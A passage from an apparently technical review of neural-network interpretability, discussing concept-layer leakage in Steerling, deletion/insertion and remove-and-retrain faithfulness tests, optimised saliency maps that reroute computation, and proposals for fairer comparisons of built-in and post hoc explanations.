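The main objection to concept layers is leakage. Suppose the "sports" activation is 0.9 for reports on men's matches and 0.8 for reports on women's, and the concept's vector raises "he" relative to "she" by 5 logits per unit of activation. The concept then contributes 4.5 logits for men's matches and 4.0 for women's. Both numbers are exact and appear under "sports", but the difference between them carries information about gender. The combination of concepts a model uses could also carry information. Steerling picks 32 named concepts out of 33,732, and that choice could encode information much as InterpretCC's selector can.

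One of the developer's own experiments suggests that when a model relies fully on its own concept scores, training it to predict text can cause leakage by changing what those scores mean. During much of pretraining, the output layer received the correct concept labels about half the time and the model's predicted concepts otherwise. In the experiment, which used a smaller model, the researchers let the share of correct labels fall to zero. Benchmark scores didn't change, but a measure of how well the concept vectors matched their names ended near 2.6 out of 5 instead of about 3.7.

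The researchers later reduced the share of correct labels to zero in Steerling itself, after most of its training, and the match stayed at 3.77. To measure the match, a language model compares a concept's name with the words its vector promotes most. This comparison can detect a vector that promotes the wrong words, but it would miss a "sports" score that promotes sports words and also varies with gender.

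Another metric measures overlap between the named and unnamed parts. It rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, which means that overlap increased. Madsen and colleagues also say that the change indicates more overlap, but they call it a decrease. Overlap makes the division of credit between named and unnamed concepts less certain. None of the four metrics shows whether a named concept carries extra information.

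The researchers also tested the names on people. Annotators saw words typical of the passages with a given label, and 55% of their responses rated the words as a recognisable concept. In blind ratings, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators scored 3.50. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text, though the blind comparison covered only 34 concepts. The annotators judged training text and not Steerling's activations, so the study doesn't test leakage either. A direct test could take passages with the same concept labels and measure how well the activations predict something the labels leave out, such as the gender of the people described.

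Even when a model is restricted to its named concepts, the concept scores can leak other information. The restriction also discards useful information that the list of concepts doesn't cover. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid models that, like Steerling, add an unlabelled side channel to recover performance. One of them, CB-LLM, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel. This stops the model from bypassing its concepts but doesn't keep other information out of the concept scores.

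Steerling's account is also exact only from the concept layer onward. It shows that "sports" added 1.2 to a logit, but not how 32 transformer layers computed the activation. The masking scores show roughly which words mattered, but not the steps in between. FaCT's sums extend back to the pixels, but they hold the network's input-dependent matrices fixed.

### The cost in performance

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Its size depends mainly on the length of the concept list, so its share falls as the rest of the model grows. The share was about 89% in a model with 10 million other parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be less than 1% at the largest scales.

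To test whether the concept layer reduces performance more as training computation increases, the researchers trained models with and without it, including some that predict the next word and some that fill in masked words. They conclude that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance scales. The training runs they list for these models used between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50, although they describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling's training used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs.

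The curves are also hard to extrapolate because, as the researchers point out, the long concept list burdens the smallest models most, which makes the interpretable models' improvement look steeper. Among the models that predict the next word, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. If those trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The researchers' best fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a good prediction for such a long extrapolation, but it covers only the interpretable model and doesn't measure what an ordinary model would have achieved with the same training.

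The interpretability metrics also improved with scale in the smaller models. The fit to total compute predicted that concepts would supply 91.5% of Steerling's logits by the developer's measure, and the actual figure was 87.6%.

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of older open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction tuning, six benchmarks |
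|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% behind, which matches the developer's figure of roughly 10%. After instruction tuning, the other five average 45.4 and the gap grows to 26%. The concept layer may account for little of either gap, because Steerling's pretraining text contained little mathematics and code, the heavy masking hurt its performance, and the other models were trained on different data. Separating these causes would require training an ordinary model of the same size on the same text with the same schedule.

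### Building explanations in or reading ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not encourage a model to develop an internal organisation that later methods can interpret. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. A built-in design fixes the list of concepts and the meaning of a missing word before training starts. This makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but two runs could still give "sports" different contributions to the same answer.

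The practical objection to these designs is the training they require. Steerling's pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours, on top of labelling more than a trillion tokens, and the result can't explain the models people already use. Gao and colleagues note that developers have tested most built-in designs only at small or moderate scale. A list of concepts made in advance may also lack some that a model needs, and Steerling has three unnamed concepts for every named one.

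Ordinary models can be interpreted without such training. Gao and colleagues consider methods that intervene on a model's internal parts more faithful about local effects than other post hoc methods, but the results are too detailed to combine easily into an account of the whole model. Natural language autoencoders translate hidden states into text. The text can describe things nobody listed beforehand, but no equation ties its words to the model's output. Steerling has an equation that ties its concepts to the output, but most of those concepts were not named in training.

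Post hoc methods and built-in designs can also be combined. FaCT makes a tool for interpreting trained models part of the computation itself, and other researchers have fine-tuned existing language models into B-cos models instead of training them from scratch. Gao and colleagues suggest using post hoc methods to test built-in designs. One such test would be to train a classifier to predict gender from Steerling's "sports" score, without changing the model.

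## Deletion and insertion tests and how they can mislead

Training a classifier to predict gender from Steerling's "sports" score would check only one label in one model. Researchers usually compare explanation methods more generally by removing the pixels or words that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. This test works for any model and any ranking, but a good score doesn't show that the explanation describes how the model reached its original answer.

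### Two scores from one ranking

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores that don't depend on people marking the object in a photograph, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road. For the deletion score, software removes pixels in order of importance and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. For the insertion score, it starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. With $n$ steps,

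$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(x_{+k})$$

where $x_{-k}$ is the image without its $k$ top-ranked groups of pixels, $x_{+k}$ contains only those groups, and $p$ is the probability of the class. Each average approximates the area under the curve of the output. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

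Suppose a photograph consists of five patches: a dog's face, body and tail, some grass and some sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if it receives the face, or both the body and the tail, and 0.1 otherwise. Map A ranks the patches face, grass, sky, body, tail. Map B ranks them body, face, tail, grass, sky.

| Step | Map A, deletion | Map B, deletion | Map A, insertion | Map B, insertion |
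|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

One attribution map can score better on insertion while another scores better on deletion, because insertion measures whether the top patches are enough for the model's answer and deletion measures whether the answer needs them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that such conflicts aren't measurement errors. A ranking of patches doesn't show whether the top ones are meant to be sufficient or necessary, so researchers have to justify their choice of score by what the explanation is for.

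*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper favors deletion because the first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts far from it.

### Images unlike any in training

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that if the restored region is oval, a classifier may classify it as a balloon on a plain background, so they used a blurred background for insertion. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

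Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that much of a fall in accuracy can come from the replacement itself. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar.

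The choice of replacement can determine whether explanations appear to beat a random ranking. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they filled patches with a value darker than anything in the scans, the best method had a deletion score of 0.346 and a random ranking had 0.355. When they instead masked patches out of the transformer's attention calculation, the two best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. They consider attention masking more reliable. It separates the methods better, but that alone doesn't make it valid, because the classifier may not have learned to handle missing patches either.

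Training a model on masked inputs, as Guide Labs did with Steerling, addresses this problem directly. Another option is to fill the gaps with realistic content from a generative model, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that someone then has to check the generative model too.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly.

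On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, ROAR correctly identified the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed, whereas without retraining it fell early even though the features removed were useless. On three photo datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

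Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose the original network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a map correctly ranks the snow first. Once the snow is removed from the training images, the retrained network can learn to use the ears instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once all the redundant evidence is gone. That drop would show that the evidence was redundant, but not which part of it the original network used.

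The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed regions. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier only on masks showing which pixels a saliency method would remove. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

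Their alternative, ROAD, fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy weighted average of its neighbours, which makes the removal hard to detect. With a fixed fill colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining then had little effect on the rankings, so ROAD skips retraining and tests the original network.

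The shape of a saliency map still affects its ROAR and ROAD scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before testing them. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The pixels that a blurred map ranks highest form compact blocks, and removing them destroys more of the object. Shape matters even when the pixels are chosen without using the network. On photographs of birds, removing half of each image as one random rectangle cut the retrained network's accuracy to 28%, while removing half as scattered random pixels left it at 71%.

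*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a single copy of the network on randomly masked inputs and uses it to test every explanation method. The test never removes more of an input than the fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning masks can't leak the answer because they don't come from any explanation, but the test still measures an altered copy, not the original network. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik and Stephani, 2024) replaces pixel removal with adversarial perturbations, changes designed to mislead the network. SmoothGrad was the best of 16 methods on this test, whereas in ROAR it had done worse than a single unsmoothed map.

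### A map optimised for the insertion score

These remedies all concern the images the network receives. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, look at what happens inside the network. They built maps to maximize the insertion score, then checked whether the score still depended on the features that had supported the original prediction.

For each photograph, their method finds five masks that keep about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, each contained in the next larger one. A mask $\alpha$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and gradient descent adjusts it to minimise

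$$-\,\ell_y\big(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_i \alpha_i - m\Big|$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, $R$ is the replacement image, $m$ is the number of pixels that the mask should keep, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping too many or too few. The final map is the average of the five masks.

On ImageNet, these unconstrained maps had insertion scores of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best of 11 existing methods. The maps consisted of scattered specks, and in a sample of 100, the largest connected piece held an average of 2.4% of the top-ranked pixels.

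Their deletion scores, 0.185 and 0.207, were the worst of all the methods, so anyone who ran both tests would have had a warning. On a vision transformer, however, the deletion score was 0.184, within the range of 0.061 to 0.243 for existing methods, so the deletion test wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### How much of the score survives

Zhang and McMillan call this failure "pathway rerouting." The network assigns the masked image to the right class, but through features that didn't support that class in the original photograph. Khakzar and colleagues found something similar in pruned networks, where previously inactive units became active.

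To measure rerouting, the researchers start with the original photograph and switch off channels in the network's last feature block. At each step, they choose the channel whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class the most, and they stop when the probability has fallen to half. They then rerun the insertion test with this set of channels, $S$, switched off throughout. The survival ratio is

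$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with } S \text{ switched off}}{\text{insertion score of the intact network}}$$

For example, if a map's score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4. A high ratio means the map's score hardly depends on the channels that the original prediction relied on. The researchers choose $S$ before testing any map and use the same set for all maps.

The unconstrained maps had ratios of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. Eight existing methods had ratios of 0.357–0.418 on VGG16 and 0.382–0.457 on ResNet50. These lower values are roughly as expected, because the original photograph also loses at least half its probability when the same channels are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 barely changed any method's score, so the effect depends on which channels are switched off.

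A high ratio doesn't prove that the network used an entirely new route. $S$ contains only enough channels to halve the probability, so other channels that supported the original answer remain, and the optimised image may activate them much more strongly. If a class leads a single rival by 10 logits, a drop of 3 in its lead barely changes its probability, but if it leads by 2, the same drop cuts its probability from 0.88 to 0.27.

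The hidden values do not rule out this possibility. In the last block of VGG16, their mean squared difference from the original values was 3.62 for the unconstrained maps and 0.57 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But the unconstrained maps kept the direction of the hidden values closer to the original than integrated gradients did (a cosine of 0.34 against 0.26). The score clearly depends less on the selected channels, but this could come from new features, from existing features being activated too strongly, or both.

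A test with all-black images shows that the masks can also create evidence. The researchers started from a black image and optimised it separately towards each of 999 ImageNet classes. The network's top answer was the requested class in 94.7% of trials on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. A black image contains no object, but the mask can draw a pattern by mixing black with a different replacement colour. This is an extreme form of the balloon problem described by Petsiuk and colleagues. The percentages measure how often the procedure can produce a class when optimised for it, not how often it created evidence in real photographs.

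### Filtering the optimisation

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, restricts how the optimisation may change the network's hidden values. Let $h$ be a unit's value on the original photograph, $\tilde h$ its value on the masked image, and $\gamma$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde h$. Gradient descent lowers $\tilde h$ when $\gamma$ is positive and raises it when $\gamma$ is negative. The strict version of ClipGrad replaces $\gamma$ with

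$$\tilde\gamma = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h, \text{ or } \gamma \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a unit was originally at 2 and is now at 3, the filter blocks updates that would raise it further but allows updates that would lower it. A looser version blocks only updates that would raise units that were off in the original photograph. Neither version changes the network's weights or forward pass.

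| Maps | Insertion, VGG16 and ResNet50 | Survival ratio | Black images that produced the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | Up to 0.487 and 0.566 | 0.357–0.418 and 0.382–0.457 | Not tested |
| Unconstrained | 0.729 and 0.849 | 0.793 and 0.822 | 94.7% and 97.1% |
| Strict ClipGrad | 0.512 and 0.590 | 0.360 and 0.422 | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| Looser ClipGrad | 0.566 and 0.626 | 0.423 and 0.458 | 0.1% and 0.1% |

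The strict filter brings the survival ratio back to the level of existing methods, but it lowers the insertion scores on these two networks by 0.217 and 0.259. The filtered maps still beat the best existing method on both networks, and their deletion scores improve. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the strict version scored 0.513, below Grad-CAM's 0.588.

A normal survival ratio isn't enough to show that a map is reliable. With another version of the filter, which only stops values from falling further below their original level, the ratio on VGG16 was 0.424, yet 95.2% of black images still produced the requested class. The test on the vision transformer masked image patches instead of channels. The strict filter lowered the ratio there from 0.453 to 0.397, but two existing methods had ratios of 0.467 and 0.462, so this version of the measure didn't single out the unconstrained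 maps.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge other limits. Setting channels to zero can put the network in an unnatural state, and replacing them with their average sometimes gave ratios above 1. They also didn't test whether ROAD's fill or adversarial perturbations would prevent rerouting.

### What the scores mean for maps and traces

A saliency map can therefore score highest on an insertion test without describing the original computation. The risk is greatest for methods that optimise a mask against the model's output, since they can exploit the test directly. Grad-CAM and similar methods had ordinary survival ratios, so the results don't suggest that they get their scores this way.

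A faithful routing trace can fail these tests because it doesn't rank pixels or words. Given "Expert 41 in layer 3, expert 7 in layer 4", the software has nothing to remove. Someone could convert the trace into a ranking, as Abraha and Lucet did for time series, but a poor score might then reflect the conversion and not the trace. Even an exact record that does rank pixels can score worse than a partial one, as the full sum over active paths did in the insertion test by Lim and colleagues.

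### Is control over the output enough?

A defender of insertion scores could reply that a map which controls the output is useful whatever happens inside the network, and this is often right for people who want to change a decision. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a loan applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or enquiries would, and a test of the effect on the output would find this.

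The reply depends on testing changes that the user could make. An applicant can correct a wrong entry, but users don't submit photographs reduced to scattered specks. The unconstrained maps also controlled the convolutional networks' output in only one direction. Restoring their top-ranked pixels produced the class quickly, but removing those pixels lowered its probability more slowly than removing the pixels ranked highest by the other methods.

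Knowing which pixels control the output also isn't enough for someone who needs to know the basis of a past decision. A developer checking whether a network relied on the background could fix the wrong fault if the map shows pixels that affect the output through other features. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and Shanklin and colleagues cite official guidance that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A factor that could have led to the same refusal in another way would not meet that standard.

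## How to compare built-in and post hoc explanations fairly

A lender who must give reasons for refusing a loan could use a model that produces an explanation during its forward pass or apply a saliency method to an ordinary model. Few published comparisons would help the lender choose. Some test the two kinds of explanation on different models. Others convert unlike explanations into scores in a way that determines the result, or use a test that one kind passes by construction.

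### Turning a route into a score

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made an early attempt to measure both kinds of explanation on one scale. They drew 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Their software can redraw any bird without its beak, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

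To compare a heat map with a list of prototypes, they converted each explanation into one importance score per body part. The benchmark's correctness score is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the part scores and the drops in the logit when each part is removed. A score of 0.5 therefore means no relationship. Hesse and colleagues warned that comparing different types of explanation in this way isn't entirely fair.

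ProtoPNet shows how much a score can depend on the conversion. This network compares image patches with stored prototypes, much as ProtoTree does, and its correctness score was 0.24. That is a correlation of −0.52, which would mean the explanation tended to rank the parts in reverse. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the benchmark's code, and fixing it raised the score to 0.75. The code also drew a box around each matching region and credited everything inside it equally. Using the network's own similarity maps instead raised the score to 0.83, again without any change to the model, although three completeness scores fell by 0.04 to 0.07. *SIC* (2025), which presents a rival design, still lists ProtoPNet at 0.24, below its own 0.72, but the corrected code would put ProtoPNet slightly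 ahead.

### Different models and built-in advantages

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) moved the test to real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches, blanked one patch at a time, and correlated the drop in the logit with the patch's attribution score. Before the test, they fine-tuned each network on both intact photographs and photographs with one random patch missing.

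The best of the general-purpose post hoc methods, a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.255 on an ordinary ResNet-50. The built-in explanation of a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314, and that of BagNet scored 0.797. BagNet classifies many small regions of a photograph separately and adds up the evidence, so blanking a patch removes roughly what that patch contributed. Its high score therefore mostly reflects how simple the model is, and doesn't show that BagNet's own map would beat integrated gradients applied to BagNet. This simplicity also lowers accuracy, since BagNet classified 68.4% of the photographs correctly and the ResNet-50 76.9%.

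Post hoc methods can have the same kind of advantage. Occlusion run with this benchmark's patches and blank fill would get a perfect score, because the benchmark uses that same measurement as its ground truth.

Even when the correct explanations are known, a comparison can be unfair if the methods explain different models. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) built B-cos networks that classify graphs. In one of their datasets, a molecule's class depends on which halogen it contains and where its two halogen atoms sit on a ring, so the correct explanation consists of those two atoms and the ring's six carbons. Across their datasets, the B-cos explanations matched the known reasons better than integrated gradients or GNNExplainer, a post hoc method for graphs. But they ran those two methods on a separate ReLU network. If that network relied partly on other atoms, a faithful explanation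 would include them and score lower as a result.

### Comparisons on one model

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, came closer to a fair test. They converted BERT, an older language model, into a B-cos model and compared its built-in explanation with several post hoc methods on that same model. They masked from 10% to 90% of the words, in steps of 10 points and starting with the top-ranked, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the results in percentage points for news topics, film reviews and hate speech. LIME, one of the post hoc methods, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of the text.

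| Explanation | News | Reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in B-cos split | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| Attention weights | 33.5 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 15.9 | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| Best post hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

The built-in split, a fixed-route attribution, beat every post hoc method on the same model, even LIME, which suits the test because it learns from masked texts. The split was also much better than gradient times input at finding words that mattered.

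On news topics, sampled Shapley values scored 44.0 for ordinary BERT but only 15.9 for the B-cos model. The same method can score well or badly depending on the model, so comparing scores across models is weak evidence of which method is better.

In another test, which involves no masking, Wang and colleagues joined texts from different classes and measured the share of positive credit for a class that fell on the text from that class. The built-in split again beat every method on the same model, with 87.9%, 70.3% and 77.6% for the three tasks. On film reviews, Shapley values on ordinary BERT did slightly better, with 71.3% against 70.3%. Both tests measure where the credit goes, but not whether its size predicts the size of a change.

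The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe in *MIB*, tests claims about a model's internal connections. A method submits a circuit, a subset of connections that should be enough for a task. The benchmark keeps these connections and gives everything else the values it would have had for a different prompt. It fixes the pairs of prompts in advance and keeps one test set private. If $m$ is the correct answer's lead in logits over the answer to the other prompt, the circuit's score is

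$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 in the full model and trails by 2 when nothing is kept. A circuit that produces a lead of 2.5 has $f = (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$. The benchmark averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so the best possible result is 0.

One of the methods, information flow routes, uses only the original forward pass. It keeps a connection if the output of one part closely resembles the input of the next. On GPT-2, with sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, it scored 0.42, where lower is better. A gradient method that approximates patching scored 0.03, and random circuits scored 0.75. The gradient method did best in all 11 combinations of model and task, and information flow routes did worse than random circuits in three.

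This is the clearest result against a forward-pass record on the same model, but the gradient method used the alternative prompts that also appear in this kind of test, and information flow routes didn't. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen. The two methods tied at 0.71, where 1 is perfect, at telling the circuit's connections from the others. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection separately, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random circuits. Mueller and colleagues ran patching on fewer examples, and they note that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

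Results also vary a lot between models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later entries to the benchmark, including a method by Brunello and co-workers that scores whole paths from input to output. This path method scored 0.02 on GPT-2, slightly better than the gradient method, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5, where the gradient method scored 0.02.

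### Predicting what an intervention will do

None of these comparisons involves forcing a model onto a different route, and most test only a ranking or selection of parts. A fairer test would use each explanation to predict numerically how a list of interventions will affect the same model.

1. Freeze a model that produces the record, and run both kinds of explanation on it. Allow both the same number of extra runs and the same alternative inputs.
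2. Choose the interventions before computing any explanation, and train the model to handle them.
3. Include changes to the input that leave the route alone, changes to the input that switch it, and direct changes to the route with the input untouched.
4. Fix a rule that turns each explanation into a predicted change in the logit. Fit any adjustable numbers on a separate set of calibration cases.
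5. Record the predictions, carry out the interventions on held-out cases, and compare.

Researchers have to choose the interventions early because the choice can determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on a ResNet-50, and the ranking changed with what replaced the deleted pixels. Training the model on the interventions seems to make the ranking less sensitive to the fill. After their fine-tuning, Hesse and colleagues found that the rankings with random and blurred fills had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for a blank fill. Shanklin and colleagues usefully add that the procedure for choosing comparison inputs should make no additional use of the model's scores.

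The score is the mean absolute difference between the observed changes $\Delta_i$ and the predicted ones $\hat\Delta_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i|$$

In this invented example, a mixture-of-experts model has classified a film review as negative.

| Intervention | Observed change | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask "not", which switches the route | −4 | −3 | −1 |
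| Mask "film", which doesn't | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Replace expert 41 with the runner-up | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean error | | 0.33 | 2 |

Explanation A is clearly better. If the average change in the calibration cases was −2, B is worse than no explanation, because predicting −2 every time would give a mean error of 1.67, which is lower than B's. Every comparison should include a constant guess like this as a baseline.

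A rank correlation would miss some serious errors. Predictions of −8, −2 and 0 put the three changes in the right order, but their mean error is also 1.67. A method can also find the features that matter and get the direction of their effects wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder with the measured effects of steering each feature. With a linear classifier, the Shapley-based scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects and −0.054 with their direction. The classifier's own weights had a higher correlation with direction, at 0.410.

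An evaluation should report errors separately for cases where the route changed. In the earlier model with one router and two experts, the fixed-route attribution exactly predicts the effects of removing $x_2$ and of lowering $x_1$ to 0.05, but it is wrong by 8 when $x_1$ falls to −0.1 and the route switches. Reporting only the mean error of 2.67 would hide that all of the error comes from the case where the route changed.

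A routing trace doesn't provide any of these predictions on its own. A rule has to convert an entry such as "expert 41, weight 0.3" into a prediction, for example by multiplying the weight by the average effect of replacing expert 41 in the calibration cases. The test then measures the trace and the calibration together. To give saliency equal help, researchers should apply it to expert outputs and router scores as well as to words. Where an explanation still provides no prediction, researchers can use the calibration average instead.

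Finally, no explanation method may run the intervention whose effect it has to predict. The agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues contains the same rule. Occlusion could still be included, for example by using the effects of masking single words to predict the effect of masking several together.

### Controls

A low error could have causes other than a faithful explanation. Each control in the table removes one of them.

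| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Inert routing, with weights set by the software | Weights that seem to show influence although the model learned nothing about routing, as in Javadov's experiment |
| Shuffled routing, with each case given another case's trace | Predictions that rest on general knowledge of the model and not on this decision |
| Explanations computed from a copy with random weights | Explanations that reflect only the input or the architecture |
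| A cause planted in the model | Good predictions that credit the wrong parts |
| Removing likely substitutes together | Mistaking a part with a backup for a part with no role |
| Removing random parts of the same number and size | Damage that any removal of that size would cause |

Planting a cause means fixing the mechanism inside the model. Using data with a known cause isn't enough, because the model can learn a shortcut instead. *Mixture of Wide Experts* uses a known-cause task to show what an expert's selection reveals about the data, but it doesn't fix the model's mechanism. Mueller and colleagues do fix it, by choosing the circuit, and the same approach could give a router a known rule.

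Circuits that researchers have found by hand are a weaker answer key. *MechRL* (2026) compares automatically discovered circuits with published ones, and also checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size doesn't reproduce it. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which examined 1,680 outputs of four discovery methods on 14 tasks, found that the reference circuit for one task reached only 34% on held-out behaviour, and that several automatic methods found circuits that did better. The usual faithfulness score sometimes ranked the circuit that did worse on held-out behaviour higher, even between circuits of the same size from the same method. This strongly supports scoring explanations on cases that weren't used to choose them.

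When two experts are redundant, a test that removes only one at a time can give a perfect score to an explanation that assigns no credit to either. Suppose either expert is enough to add 4 to a logit. Removing one changes nothing, and removing both lowers the logit by 4. An explanation that assigns 0 to each expert predicts both single removals exactly but is wrong by 4 on the double removal. An explanation that assigns 2 to each is wrong by 2 on each single removal and right about the double removal. Over all three interventions, both explanations have a mean error of 1.33.

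Researchers should also repeat the comparison with other kinds of removal and other samples of data. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for testing circuits, reports results for several of each because the choice of removal can reverse the ranking of methods. When the model gives the same answer on an altered input, researchers should check that it didn't reach that answer through a different route.

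### Testing the labels on people

The numerical test does not use the labels given to experts or concepts. A trace could predict the effect of every intervention even if the labels "Java" and "geography" were swapped, so the labels must be tested separately.

Asking people which explanation they prefer is an inadequate test because it measures plausibility. People found Wang and colleagues' B-cos explanations easier to interpret than post hoc ones, but that finding is separate from the masking results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a better task, in which an observer predicts the model's answer to an altered question. One group would see only the model's original answer, a second would see the answer and a saliency map, and a third would see the answer and the labeled route. A fourth would see the same things as the third, but with the labels shuffled among the experts. If the third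 and fourth groups predict equally well, the labels aren't helping, even if the trace is accurate.

Pictures used as labels need the same test. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes. Only 510 showed a body part that also appeared in the matching prototype, and 26.3% contained no part of the bird, so someone who took these pictures as the model's reasons would often look at the wrong thing.

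### Measuring the cost and reading the results

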